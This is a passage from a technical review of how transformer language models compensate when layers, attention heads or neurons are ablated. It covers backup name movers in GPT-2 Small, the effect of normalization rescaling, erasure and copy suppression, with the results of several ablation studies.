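Other researchers have removed a layer's attention and MLP together, so that the residual stream passes through the layer unchanged. The experiment goes back to Veit and colleagues, whose image networks hardly suffered from losing a block even though they, too, were trained without stochastic depth. Veit and colleagues explained this by path length. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. Even the longest of these paths skips more than two thirds of the network, so deleting one block leaves many of them intact. This explanation doesn't require any later block to change its behaviour.

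In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) repeated the layer-deletion experiment in a transformer, as far as they knew for the first time. Deleting the first layer did serious harm, but deleting any other layer raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, almost imperceptibly.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the experiment to five families of language models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They either deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent layers, for example running layer 4 before layer 3. They tested the models on a million tokens from The Pile, without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at ranking the right token first. Deletions and swaps in the middle of a model did little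 harm, and results on standard benchmarks followed the same pattern.

The exceptions were the first layer and, in some models, the last two. Removing or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and the model then spread its probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models but not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer belongs with the initial encoding, because it translates tokens into the form that the rest of the network uses. The first layer is therefore indispensable, like any layer of VGG, the image network without skip connections, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it selects some contents and shuts out others.

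In the middle layers, swapping neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer. A swapped layer still adds its output to the residual stream, though it computes that output from a slightly different input. If layer 4 depended heavily on what layer 3 wrote, running layer 4 first should have done a lot of harm. The small effect suggests that neighbouring layers compute much of their output independently, which is hard to reconcile with a single middle layer whose output all the following layers need immediately. Layers further apart may depend on each other, because layer 15 could still read what layer 10 wrote after any swap of two neighbours.

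Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to many components that promote the same token, and they tested this without removing anything. They recorded 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL, some that raise the scores of certain tokens and others that lower them. They trained a simple classifier on a neuron's activity one position before the last word to predict whether that word would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were score-lowering ones, which predicted the ending about as well as the model itself did. Groups of score-raising neurons did better than any single neuron. Information about the coming word was therefore present in many places at once.

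Deletion experiments alone can't show whether a model compensated for a missing layer or had nothing to compensate for. Lad and colleagues report that layers in the first half of a model make little progress towards the next token while they build up features of the text. If a layer with a direct effect near zero is deleted, the model may repair the loss, or it may not have needed the layer for that token, and the output looks the same either way. Separating the two cases requires comparing the effect of deletion with the layer's direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues did, and even their comparison is informative only where the direct effect is sizeable.

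### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2019 to 2023. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair in models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that it shrinks as models grow. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and measured the difference between the two names' logits. They zeroed the attention heads that retrieve the right name, several at a time, so the damage was broader than the loss of one head.

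Removing ten heads removes much more direct contribution from some models than from others. Gupta and colleagues therefore adjusted the damage in each Pythia model until the removed direct contribution was about 0.8 logits. They made this adjustment on one set of prompts and measured the outcome on 2,000 new ones. The table gives their averages, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

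| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost (logits) | Drop in the margin (logits) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models overcorrected, so the correct name ended up slightly further ahead than before the ablation. In the three larger ones, more than half of the loss reached the output. The drop in self-repair is closer to a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than to a steady decline. When ten heads were removed from each model, the share restored fell from about 80% at 410 million parameters to 29% at 12 billion, but the removed contribution also varied between models, from 1.3 to 3.7 logits.

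The decline may not hold in general. All the prompts came from 30 sentence templates for one task, and the study has only one trained model at each size. But Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in the OPT model family when they damaged heads by storing the heads' weights at low precision. The share of the loss that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model. They also found self-repair in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, but did not compare it with other sizes of Llama.

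The 32% for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model is less than half the figure McGrath and colleagues reported for a model of nearly the same size. The two studies differ in training data, task, the unit removed and the quantity measured, so we can't tell which difference is responsible. Neither figure therefore describes language models in general.

If self-repair does weaken with scale, the argument against a bottleneck loses some support in larger models, though perhaps less than the table suggests. The 12-billion-parameter model normally favours the right name by about 4.3 logits, so losing 0.58 logits still leaves that name well ahead. The answer survived mainly because other components were already contributing most of the margin, and self-repair added only about 0.27 logits. Any explanation of why large models tolerate damage therefore has to give ordinary redundancy more weight than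 the studies of self-repair might suggest.

### How far the measurements reach

An ablation may put a model into a state that no input would produce. Even when the replacement is a real output from another text, combining it with the rest of the computation is artificial. Rushing and Nanda warn that models were not trained on such states and may respond erratically. They first assumed that the model was deliberately repairing itself, but changed their minds after finding that the final rescaling automatically produces part of the self-repair. They suspect that more of the effect could be an uninteresting side effect of abnormal activations.

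Two later studies suggest that this explanation doesn't account for all of the compensation. Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads in Pythia-410M by rounding their weights coarsely, which left the heads running. Ten such heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54, so the model made up about two thirds of the loss. They deliberately chose a poor rounding method, and well-designed compression would do less damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested whether any disturbance as large as an ablation would provoke the same response in a hybrid image model. Its comparison disturbances matched the ablation in size and position but were unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content rather than on the size of the disturbance. If language models behave the same way, later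 layers are reacting to the loss of specific content.

The more serious limitation for the workspace question is that the standard measure covers only components' direct effect on one token's logit. Its accuracy also declines with distance from the output, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives as the reason every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. A workspace in the middle of a model would do most of its work indirectly, by making content available to later layers. Removing it might greatly lower the answer's logit even if its own direct effect was close to zero. Rushing and Nanda's formula would then give a large negative number, which they call downstream breakage, and it would be impossible to tell from that number whether a second workspace had partly taken over.

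Rushing and Nanda remark that self-repair doesn't seem to occur for previous-token heads or induction heads, though they call the observation anecdotal and give no measurements. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that came next, so after one mention of "Honus Wagner", a second "Honus" leads to "Wagner". Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair is absent because almost every text calls for these basic operations, so the model has heads dedicated to them.

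If careful measurements confirmed the remark, these heads would be among the better candidates for parts that a model can't replace. This would be easier to measure for induction heads, which directly raise a token's logit, than for previous-token heads, which act largely through the heads that read their output. Even if both kinds were irreplaceable, neither would be a bottleneck in the sense of workspace theory, because a head that always copies the preceding token has no competing contents to select from.

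## What happens when the main heads and their backups are removed together

To distinguish several routes into a bottleneck from a path around it, an experimenter has to remove the interchangeable routes together, which requires knowing which routes are interchangeable. Researchers know this best for one task in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In this task, which Gupta and colleagues used, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

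### How GPT-2 Small finds the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this computation to 26 attention heads. They measured performance by the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. To find the heads, they worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with the output it gave on a sentence about three unrelated people, and measured how much the margin changed. They made this replacement only along a chosen path, such as the direct path to the logits.

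The heads together find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads, supply the same signal.
- Suppression heads, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John), bring this signal to the last word of the prompt. It changes what the name movers look for, so that they attend less to "John".
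- Three name movers attend from the last word to the earlier names, mostly to "Mary", and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.
- Two negative name movers attend in the same way but lower the name's logit, a behaviour that later work explains as copy suppression.
- Eight backup name movers take over much of the copying once the three name movers are gone.

Wang and colleagues came across the backups while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of the three they had already found with averages over the sentences about unrelated people, and the margin fell by only 5%. Then they looked for the heads that now had the largest direct effect on the margin and kept eight that had no other role in the circuit.

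Of these eight backup heads, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the repeated name, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. "Backup" therefore describes their shared response to the damage rather than a single mechanism.

### Measuring each head twice

A perfectly dormant backup does nothing in the undamaged model, so removing it has no effect, just as if it were irrelevant to the task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, get around this by removing each head twice, once from the undamaged model and once from a model that has already lost its three name movers. They then rank the other 141 heads by how much the effect grew. If $z$ stands for the logits, $S$ for the set of name movers and $u$ for the head under test, the score is

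$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

where the subscript lists what is missing. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability it has in the undamaged model, averaged over prompts. A head that matters equally in both conditions gets a score of zero, however important it is.

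Gong and colleagues checked the ranking against the eight documented backups using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one from the undamaged model scored 0.60. Ranking them by the damage after the name movers had been removed scored 0.76, and ranking them by how much the damage grew between the two conditions scored 0.94. However, only four of the eight backups were in its first eight places, and about six were in the first twenty.

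Some of this agreement comes from the shared method, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second reference list using only the undamaged model. It contained heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but normally contribute little. Three of the five heads were documented backups, and the growth score identified the heads on the list with a ROC-AUC of 0.98.

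They also tested whether comparable damage elsewhere would activate the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in lost margin, size of output change and depth. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.94 for the name movers. The backups evidently respond to the loss of what the name movers supply, which counts against compensation being only an erratic reaction to an abnormal state.

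The backups also responded gradually, with no threshold at which they switched on. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose by about 4% of its original value at each step.

### How much the backups restore

Gong and colleagues set the name movers' outputs to zero and used a single sentence pattern, whereas Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs with averages and used 15 patterns. Gong and colleagues started with a lower margin, 2.57, and removing the name movers reduced it to 2.29. The table shows where the margin came from before and after the removal. The row for MLP layers and everything else is the total minus the heads' contributions.

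| Source of the margin | Undamaged | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| MLP layers and everything else | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Changes elsewhere restored 2.24 of the lost 2.52, or 89%. The backups account for about half of that, and the rest came from heads outside the documented group, which together had favoured "John" and now favoured "Mary". These heads include the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had seen both subtract less after the name movers were removed, and one began to add to the margin. The model therefore kept its answer partly because a second group of heads supplied the name and partly because other heads no longer reduced its margin.

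The backups' contribution of 0.57 in the undamaged model also raises the question of whether they already act before any removal.

### Removing both groups

Next, Gong and colleagues removed the backups as well. The last column of this table is again a subtraction.

| Removed heads | Separate losses, summed | Loss when removed together | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.29 |
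| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

Removing either group alone does slightly less damage than the total from removing its heads one at a time. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times the total for all eleven heads, whereas removing a random set of eleven heads together does roughly the same damage as the total from removing them one at a time. Experiments that remove only one head or one group at a time therefore underestimate how much the answer depends on these eleven heads.

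Yet half of the margin remained, and the model still got 71% of the prompts right. The backups were contributing 1.68 when they were removed, so if nothing else had changed, the margin would have dropped from 2.29 to 0.61. It dropped only to 1.27, so another 0.66 must have come from elsewhere, possibly from more heads among the 133, the MLP layers or the rescaling of the residual stream. Gong and colleagues break the margin down only after the first removal, so their figures don't separate these possibilities.

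Gong and colleagues found further evidence for this by removing the name movers and freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the undamaged run, so that the backups couldn't respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does support the answer. But that response had added 1.11 to the margin, so other parts made up for about half of its loss.

The list of eight backups is clearly incomplete. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth scores, only four of which were documented backups, caused a drop of 0.90. Freezing the eight whose direct contribution had changed most, a set that repeatedly included one of the negative name movers, caused a drop of 1.62. Freezing random sets caused an average drop of 0.27, with a wide spread.

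Wang and colleagues had found signs that their circuit was missing parts when they tested it for completeness. They call a circuit complete if it and the whole model perform alike after any set of heads is removed from both. Removing randomly chosen sets revealed no large gap, but a search for gaps found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, which is 87% of the original margin.

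### Other tasks and other models

Only this task in GPT-2 Small has a documented list of backups. To test their score elsewhere, Gong and colleagues removed other groups of heads, froze each remaining head in turn and measured how much more performance the model lost. They tested four kinds of head with three prompt patterns each. The growth score agreed in direction with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and close to zero for duplicate-token heads. So although the score finds the known backups very well, it predicts poorly which heads do the repair in general.

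Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, with up to about 8 billion parameters. On repeated sequences of random tokens, they removed each model's four strongest induction heads plus the ten other heads with the highest growth scores. In every model, this did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the same four heads plus ten random ones. But in three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the ten with the highest growth scores. A ranking based on gradients in the undamaged model did about as well as the growth score on average.

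These comparisons don't establish that induction heads have backups. They measure the total damage from removing all 14 heads, which doesn't show whether a given head was important from the start or became important only after the first four were removed. Rushing and Nanda remark that induction heads seem not to be repaired, and that question is still open.

### Redundancy as an OR gate

Wang and colleagues illustrated the problem of incomplete circuits with a model in which two identical routes meet in an OR operation, so that either one is enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalized this to three ways that components can combine. In an AND gate, the receiving component works only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

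Removing one input at a time reveals every member of an AND gate but none of an OR gate. Testing all combinations would solve this, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. So Chen and colleagues also run the experiment in reverse. They start from a run on an altered prompt, such as one with "Alice" in place of the second "John", and put back one component's output from the original prompt. In an OR gate, restoring any one input restores the result, so this reveals every member. An input that shows up only when restored belongs to an OR gate, one that shows up only when removed belongs to an AND gate, and one that shows up both ways belongs to an ADDER.

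When they applied this to GPT-2 Small on the same task, OR gates almost always joined heads of the same type. For example, several induction heads fed the same suppression head, and several suppression heads fed the same backup name mover. The three name movers instead formed an ADDER at the output, and ADDER gates contributed the most to the output overall.

A transformer adds up the heads' contributions to a logit, so two heads with fixed outputs can't form an OR gate there. The name movers and backups act like an imperfect OR gate only because the backups' outputs change when the name movers are missing. This kind of redundancy therefore requires the input to the later heads to differ from normal, even if the only difference is the absence of what the name movers usually add.

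The scheme can't be used to measure how much of a model is redundant. Chen and colleagues have to assume that the removing and restoring searches match when they find the same number of connections. Otherwise, they would mislabel some ADDER gates as AND or OR. The share of OR connections also varied with the search method. But OR gates help explain why automated searches return different circuits from one run to the next, since a search that keeps one member of the gate can discard the rest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar effect for entire circuits. When the inputs varied in a controlled way, the search returned circuits with different structures that did the same job.

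Redundancy can also mislead methods that don't remove anything. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to sort numbers and tested them on longer lists than those seen in training. Ye selected components that had large gradients, meaning that small changes to their weights would strongly affect the error, but that had little effect when removed individually. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

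Ye reports this as damage 14 times greater than expected. That figure divides the joint loss by the average loss from a single removal, not by the sum of the single losses, so it isn't comparable with the 1.9 from GPT-2 Small. The way Ye chose the components also partly explains why the single losses were small, but it doesn't explain the joint losses. Across ten models that differed only in their random seed, the joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points, and in two models accuracy fell to zero. Ye hasn't tested pretrained language models, but the sorting models show that redundancy can have a hard limit, because a model can depend on a group of components even when it seems able to do without any one of them.

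GPT-2 Small's MLP layers show the same pattern. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues removed any one layer after the first, but it failed when they removed all of those layers together.

### Copying the name and choosing it

The eleven name movers and backups make up less than 8% of GPT-2 Small's heads, and removing them halves the margin. The name reaches the output through a specific group of heads rather than a single head. The model still tends to prefer the right name without this group, so the group isn't a single bottleneck. Its redundancy is limited, though, because losing two parts of it at once does disproportionate damage.

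But these heads mostly copy a name, and selecting which name to copy is closer to what a workspace bottleneck would have to do. In this circuit, much of the selection depends on the suppression heads. When Gong and colleagues removed those, the margin fell by 1.31, about as much as from removing all eleven name movers and backups. Extra copying heads are little help if they also depend on the suppression heads for information about which name to avoid.

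Wang and colleagues had shown this dependence more directly by replacing the suppression heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which the two people had exchanged roles. The margin for "Mary" over "John" went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" by almost as much. All later heads, including the backups, could change their outputs in response, yet they didn't restore the right answer. The swap left the name movers working but gave them misleading input. Self-repair can make up for a missing contribution without correcting a misleading one, so an experimenter who only removes heads can underestimate how much a small group controls.

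The suppression heads are still not a bottleneck in the sense of workspace theory. About half the margin remains when they are removed, and the experiments test them only on a choice between two names in one type of sentence. Their signal mainly conveys where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser extent which name it was. This signal influences the heads that copy, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it makes "Mary" available to the rest of the model for other uses.

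## How normalization, erasure and suppression produce the compensation

After ablation of the name movers in GPT-2 Small, the documented backup heads supplied only about half of the recovered margin. The self-repair formula can't identify what supplied the rest, because it adds up every change after an ablation. In each of the table's three invented cases, an experimenter removes a component with a direct effect of 1, and the components not mentioned add 9 both before and after the removal.

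| What responds | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| A backup starts to add 0.7 | 1 + 0 + 9 = 10 | 0 + 0.7 + 9 = 9.7 |
| A later component stops subtracting 0.7 | 1 − 0.7 + 9 = 9.3 | 0 + 0 + 9 = 9 |
| The final rescaling grows by 7.8% | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1.078 × 9 = 9.7 |

The logit falls by 0.3 in all three cases, so self-repair is 0.7 in each. But only the backup in the first case replaces any of the removed component's contribution. In the second case, a later component was already cancelling most of that contribution before the ablation, which removes the 0.3 that was left. In the third case, no other component changes its output.

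### Letting one part respond at a time

To tell such cases apart, researchers freeze parts of the model. They store every component's output from an undamaged run, ablate a head, and force the later components to repeat their stored outputs. If they also hold the scale factor of the final normalization at its value from the undamaged run, the logit falls by exactly the head's direct effect. They then repeat the ablated run with one part free to respond, and any difference between the two ablated runs comes from that part.

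Rushing and Nanda froze the later components and left only the final normalization free to change. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to produce nearly all self-repair, but the normalization alone restored a significant part of the lost logit. Testing heads in the last layer of the Pythia models requires no freezing, because the MLP in that layer reads the same input as the heads and so can't respond to changes in their output.

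A second method is bookkeeping. Rushing and Nanda calculated the direct effect of every later head and MLP layer before and after the ablation, using the undamaged scale factor both times, and assigned whatever remained to normalization:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{h} \Delta\text{DE}_h + \sum_{m} \Delta\text{DE}_m + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{norm}},$$

where $h$ runs over the later heads and $m$ over the later MLP layers. The last term includes the rescaling of the other components' responses as well as of the original logit.

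Another method is to freeze one group of components and let the rest of the model respond, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads. This can give a different answer from adding up what each component contributed. Freezing the backup heads reduced the compensation by only about half of what their response had added, because other components then responded more. Shares of self-repair measured by different methods are therefore not comparable and need not add up to 100%.

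### Normalization

The effect of normalization is easiest to derive for a head whose output no later component reads. Let $r$ be the residual stream at the end of the model, $w$ the direction for the correct token, and $S$ the scale factor, so that the logit is $w \cdot r / S$. The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta H$ and the scale factor to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w \cdot (r + \Delta H)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right),$$

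where $\Delta\text{DE} = w \cdot \Delta H / S$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the old scale. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula in Rushing and Nanda:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the ablation makes the residual stream smaller, $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the first term is positive for any token with a positive logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change of scale offsets almost two fifths of the loss. The effect is this large because the scale applies to the whole logit, which is twenty times the head's contribution.

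With a ratio of 1.053, the two terms cancel and the head seems to do nothing. This ratio is realistic because zeroing one last-layer head in Pythia-160M shrank the stream by around 5%. Rushing and Nanda found tokens on which zero ablation raised the logit of the right answer even though the head had been promoting it. They recommend either freezing the normalization during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation.

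They attribute the shrinking to overlap between components. When a head strongly promotes the right token, other components usually promote it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, and removing it shortens the total. A replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to point in that direction and doesn't restore the length. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, the stream's scale factor fell on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They chose this head because it showed the effect well, and for at least one head in GPT-2 Small the three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

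The final rescaling multiplies all the centred logits by the same number, ignoring any constant the model adds afterwards, so it changes the model's confidence but not which token it ranks first. Suppose that in the worked example another token has a logit of 9.8, to which the head contributes nothing. Removing the head lowers the right answer's logit from 10 to 9.5, below the other token's. Rescaling by 1.02 then raises 9.5 to 9.69 and 9.8 to about 10. Self-repair is 0.19 by the formula, but the model now gives the wrong answer, and the rescaling has slightly widened the gap between the two tokens.

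In this mechanism, no other component takes over the head's function or stops counteracting its output, so this kind of repair is not evidence of a second path to the answer.

### How large the share of normalization is

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers of several models. For each head, they used the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest, and again limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

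They warn that the figure is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of its size. Because of the limits, the average would also be 30% if normalization restored the full loss or more on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others. The limits also raise the average by counting tokens where rescaling made the loss worse as zero, and lower it by cutting off the overshoots. It is also unclear what the 30% is a share of, because the calculation divides by the head's direct effect, but elsewhere the paper describes the result as a share of self-repair. If a head recovers 60% of its direct effect in total, 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair.

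Two studies from 2026 checked whether rescaling could explain the compensation they had found. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* covers models that classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the verdict. The experiment set these neurons to the activity they have on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and other neurons that had opposed the verdict then opposed it less or began to support it. Rescaling alone multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it cannot turn opposition into support. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma 2 went from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements.

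For one such neuron in each of three models, the study calculated how much of the response the measured change of scale could produce. It could produce at most 0.6% with the plain swap, and at most 4.5% when the experimenters pushed the signal well past the opposite statement's value. In six of the twelve comparisons, rescaling would have moved the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction.

Gong and colleagues tested the backup heads in GPT-2 Small by removing the name movers again while holding the scale factor of every normalization step at its value from the undamaged model. The backups kept 81% of the growth in importance that had identified them. Average growth among the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, so the backups stood out more, and the ROC-AUC for finding them rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

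These results are compatible. They differ mainly in the quantity being rescaled. A 2% increase in a token's logit of 10 adds 0.2, which is large compared with a lost contribution of 0.5. If one neuron contributes −1.42, the same 2% changes that contribution by only about 0.03, while the response to be explained is 1.89. Normalization can therefore restore much of a lost logit while explaining almost nothing about why a particular neuron changed.

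The interventions also change the stream's length differently. If a stream has length 10 in directions that a neuron doesn't affect and 1 in the neuron's own direction, its total length is √(100 + 1), or about 10.05. Deleting the neuron's output shortens the stream to 10. Reversing the output to −1 leaves the length at 10.05, and pushing it to −3 increases the length to 10.44. A swap can therefore remove the signal without shrinking the stream. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* makes this point and does not extend its 4.5% figure to deletions.

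Freezing the normalization removed 19% of the backups' growth, but that figure doesn't translate directly into a share of the margin. Gong and colleagues deleted three heads at once, and they froze the normalization before each later layer as well as the final one, which also changed the backups' inputs. Their growth score depends on the squares of changes in the logits, so a uniform 5% increase in those changes raises the measured effect by about 10%. The experiment does establish that rescaling didn't create the backups' response.

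The rescaling in the final normalization should also play no part in the 70% compensation that McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers of their 7-billion-parameter model. They held the scale factor fixed, so the compensation has to come from layers whose outputs changed.

### Erasure

Erasure means that a later component cancels part of what an earlier one wrote. McGrath and colleagues describe two toy models, one of erasure and one of self-repair. In both, removing the first component leaves the output unchanged, but the input reaches the output only in the self-repair model.

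Erasure in a trained model is usually partial. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component has a direct effect of $x$ on a logit, and a later component reads the early one's output and adds $-0.7x$. Together they contribute $0.3x$. When an experimenter removes the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel, and its contribution may go to zero too. In that case the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the formula gives $0.7x$ of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

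If later layers always cancelled 70% of what a middle layer wrote, a model would show 70% compensation even with no backup components. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, some of the compensation came from later attention layers contributing more.

In erasure, the later component must respond to the earlier one. If a third component instead raises the contribution of one and lowers that of the other, the two contributions also partly cancel, but removing the first leaves the second unchanged, so there is no compensation. Rushing and Nanda exclude this case from their definition. To identify erasure, an experimenter has to remove the earlier component and see whether the later one's negative contribution shrinks, because a negative contribution in an undamaged run is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

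They did this for individual neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, removing a head just before it. For each of the 2% of tokens where the layer repaired most, they picked out the neuron that repaired most. On many of these tokens, that neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less once the head was removed. The layer as a whole nearly always promoted the correct token. A researcher who measured only the whole layer would see it promote the correct token more strongly after the head was removed, and could easily mistake it for a backup.

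Choosing the neuron whose contribution rose most favours neurons that started low, so some of this pattern would appear even if the neurons had no fixed erasing role. This selection effect less easily explains how much individual neurons repaired. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Rushing and Nanda tested the tokens on which the head had its highest direct effect, so they hadn't selected tokens for showing repair. In their experience, a few such neurons often accounted for the vast majority of a layer's repair.

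Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely respond to the loss of a head, while the other 40% change slightly, some up and some down. These increases and decreases largely cancel, so the few neurons that repair the most can together contribute more than the layer's total repair.

The neurons involved also differ from prompt to prompt. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular groups of related tokens. If different neurons suppress different kinds of token, the text determines which neurons can compensate by suppressing less.

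For the neurons that fit this description, the ablation only reduces how much they subtract. An erasing neuron has to detect a push towards "baseball" in the residual stream and subtract some of it, but it needs no separate access to the fact that Honus Wagner played baseball. McGrath and colleagues similarly warn that such neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt, because they respond to the model's own computations.

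Llama-7B is a partial exception. In the other models that Rushing and Nanda examined this way, the strongest repairers typically lowered the correct token's logit in the undamaged run. In Llama-7B, only the very strongest neuron typically did, so the neurons ranked below it can't have repaired the loss mainly by lowering the logit less. They may have started to promote the answer, which would be closer to a backup than to weakened suppression.

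### Copy suppression

An attention head can also suppress predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero) does this in GPT-2 Small. L10H7 is one of the two negative name movers in the name task, which had puzzled researchers because they consistently push the model towards the wrong answer.

The text "All's fair in love and" illustrates what the head does:

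1. Components in earlier layers promote "love" as the next token, because it has just occurred.
2. The stream at the word "and" now contains this prediction. L10H7 looks for the predicted token among the earlier words and attends to "love".
3. It adds a vector to the stream at "and" that lowers the logit of "love". The model ends up predicting "war".

Both conditions have to hold, because the head has nothing to attend to if the predicted token doesn't occur in the text, and it pays little attention to a token that occurs there but isn't predicted. The suppression is useful because models tend to copy too readily, and reducing this brings their confidence closer to their accuracy.

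McDougall and colleagues tested how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains by replacing the head with a version that could do only copy suppression. This version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The head has one main role across ordinary text, whereas the erasing neurons change from prompt to prompt.

In the name task, the name movers promote "Mary", which appears in the prompt. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from its logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to copy suppression. That is roughly in line with the later finding by Gong and colleagues that about half of the restored margin came from heads outside the documented backups. But the two figures come from separate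 experiments, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a valid remainder.

Wang and colleagues had noticed that one of the negative name movers began to add to the margin after the damage. Weaker suppression of "Mary" could explain this, because the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose a head lowers "Mary" by 1.5 and "John" by 0.5 in the undamaged model, for a contribution of −1 to the margin. After the name movers are gone, it lowers "Mary" by 0.4 and "John" by 0.6. Its contribution is now +0.2, which favors the right answer even though the head still lowers both logits.

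Copy suppression also complicates the freezing experiments. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the negative name mover L10H7 was repeatedly among the eight heads whose freezing lowered the margin by 1.62. If L10H7 is frozen at its old output, it keeps subtracting from "Mary" as strongly as when the name movers were promoting that name. This lowers the margin, even though L10H7 was never a substitute for the name movers. A large loss from freezing shows that a head's change helped to save the answer, but the head may have either taken over work from other heads or suppressed the answer less.

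### What could prompt a head to take over

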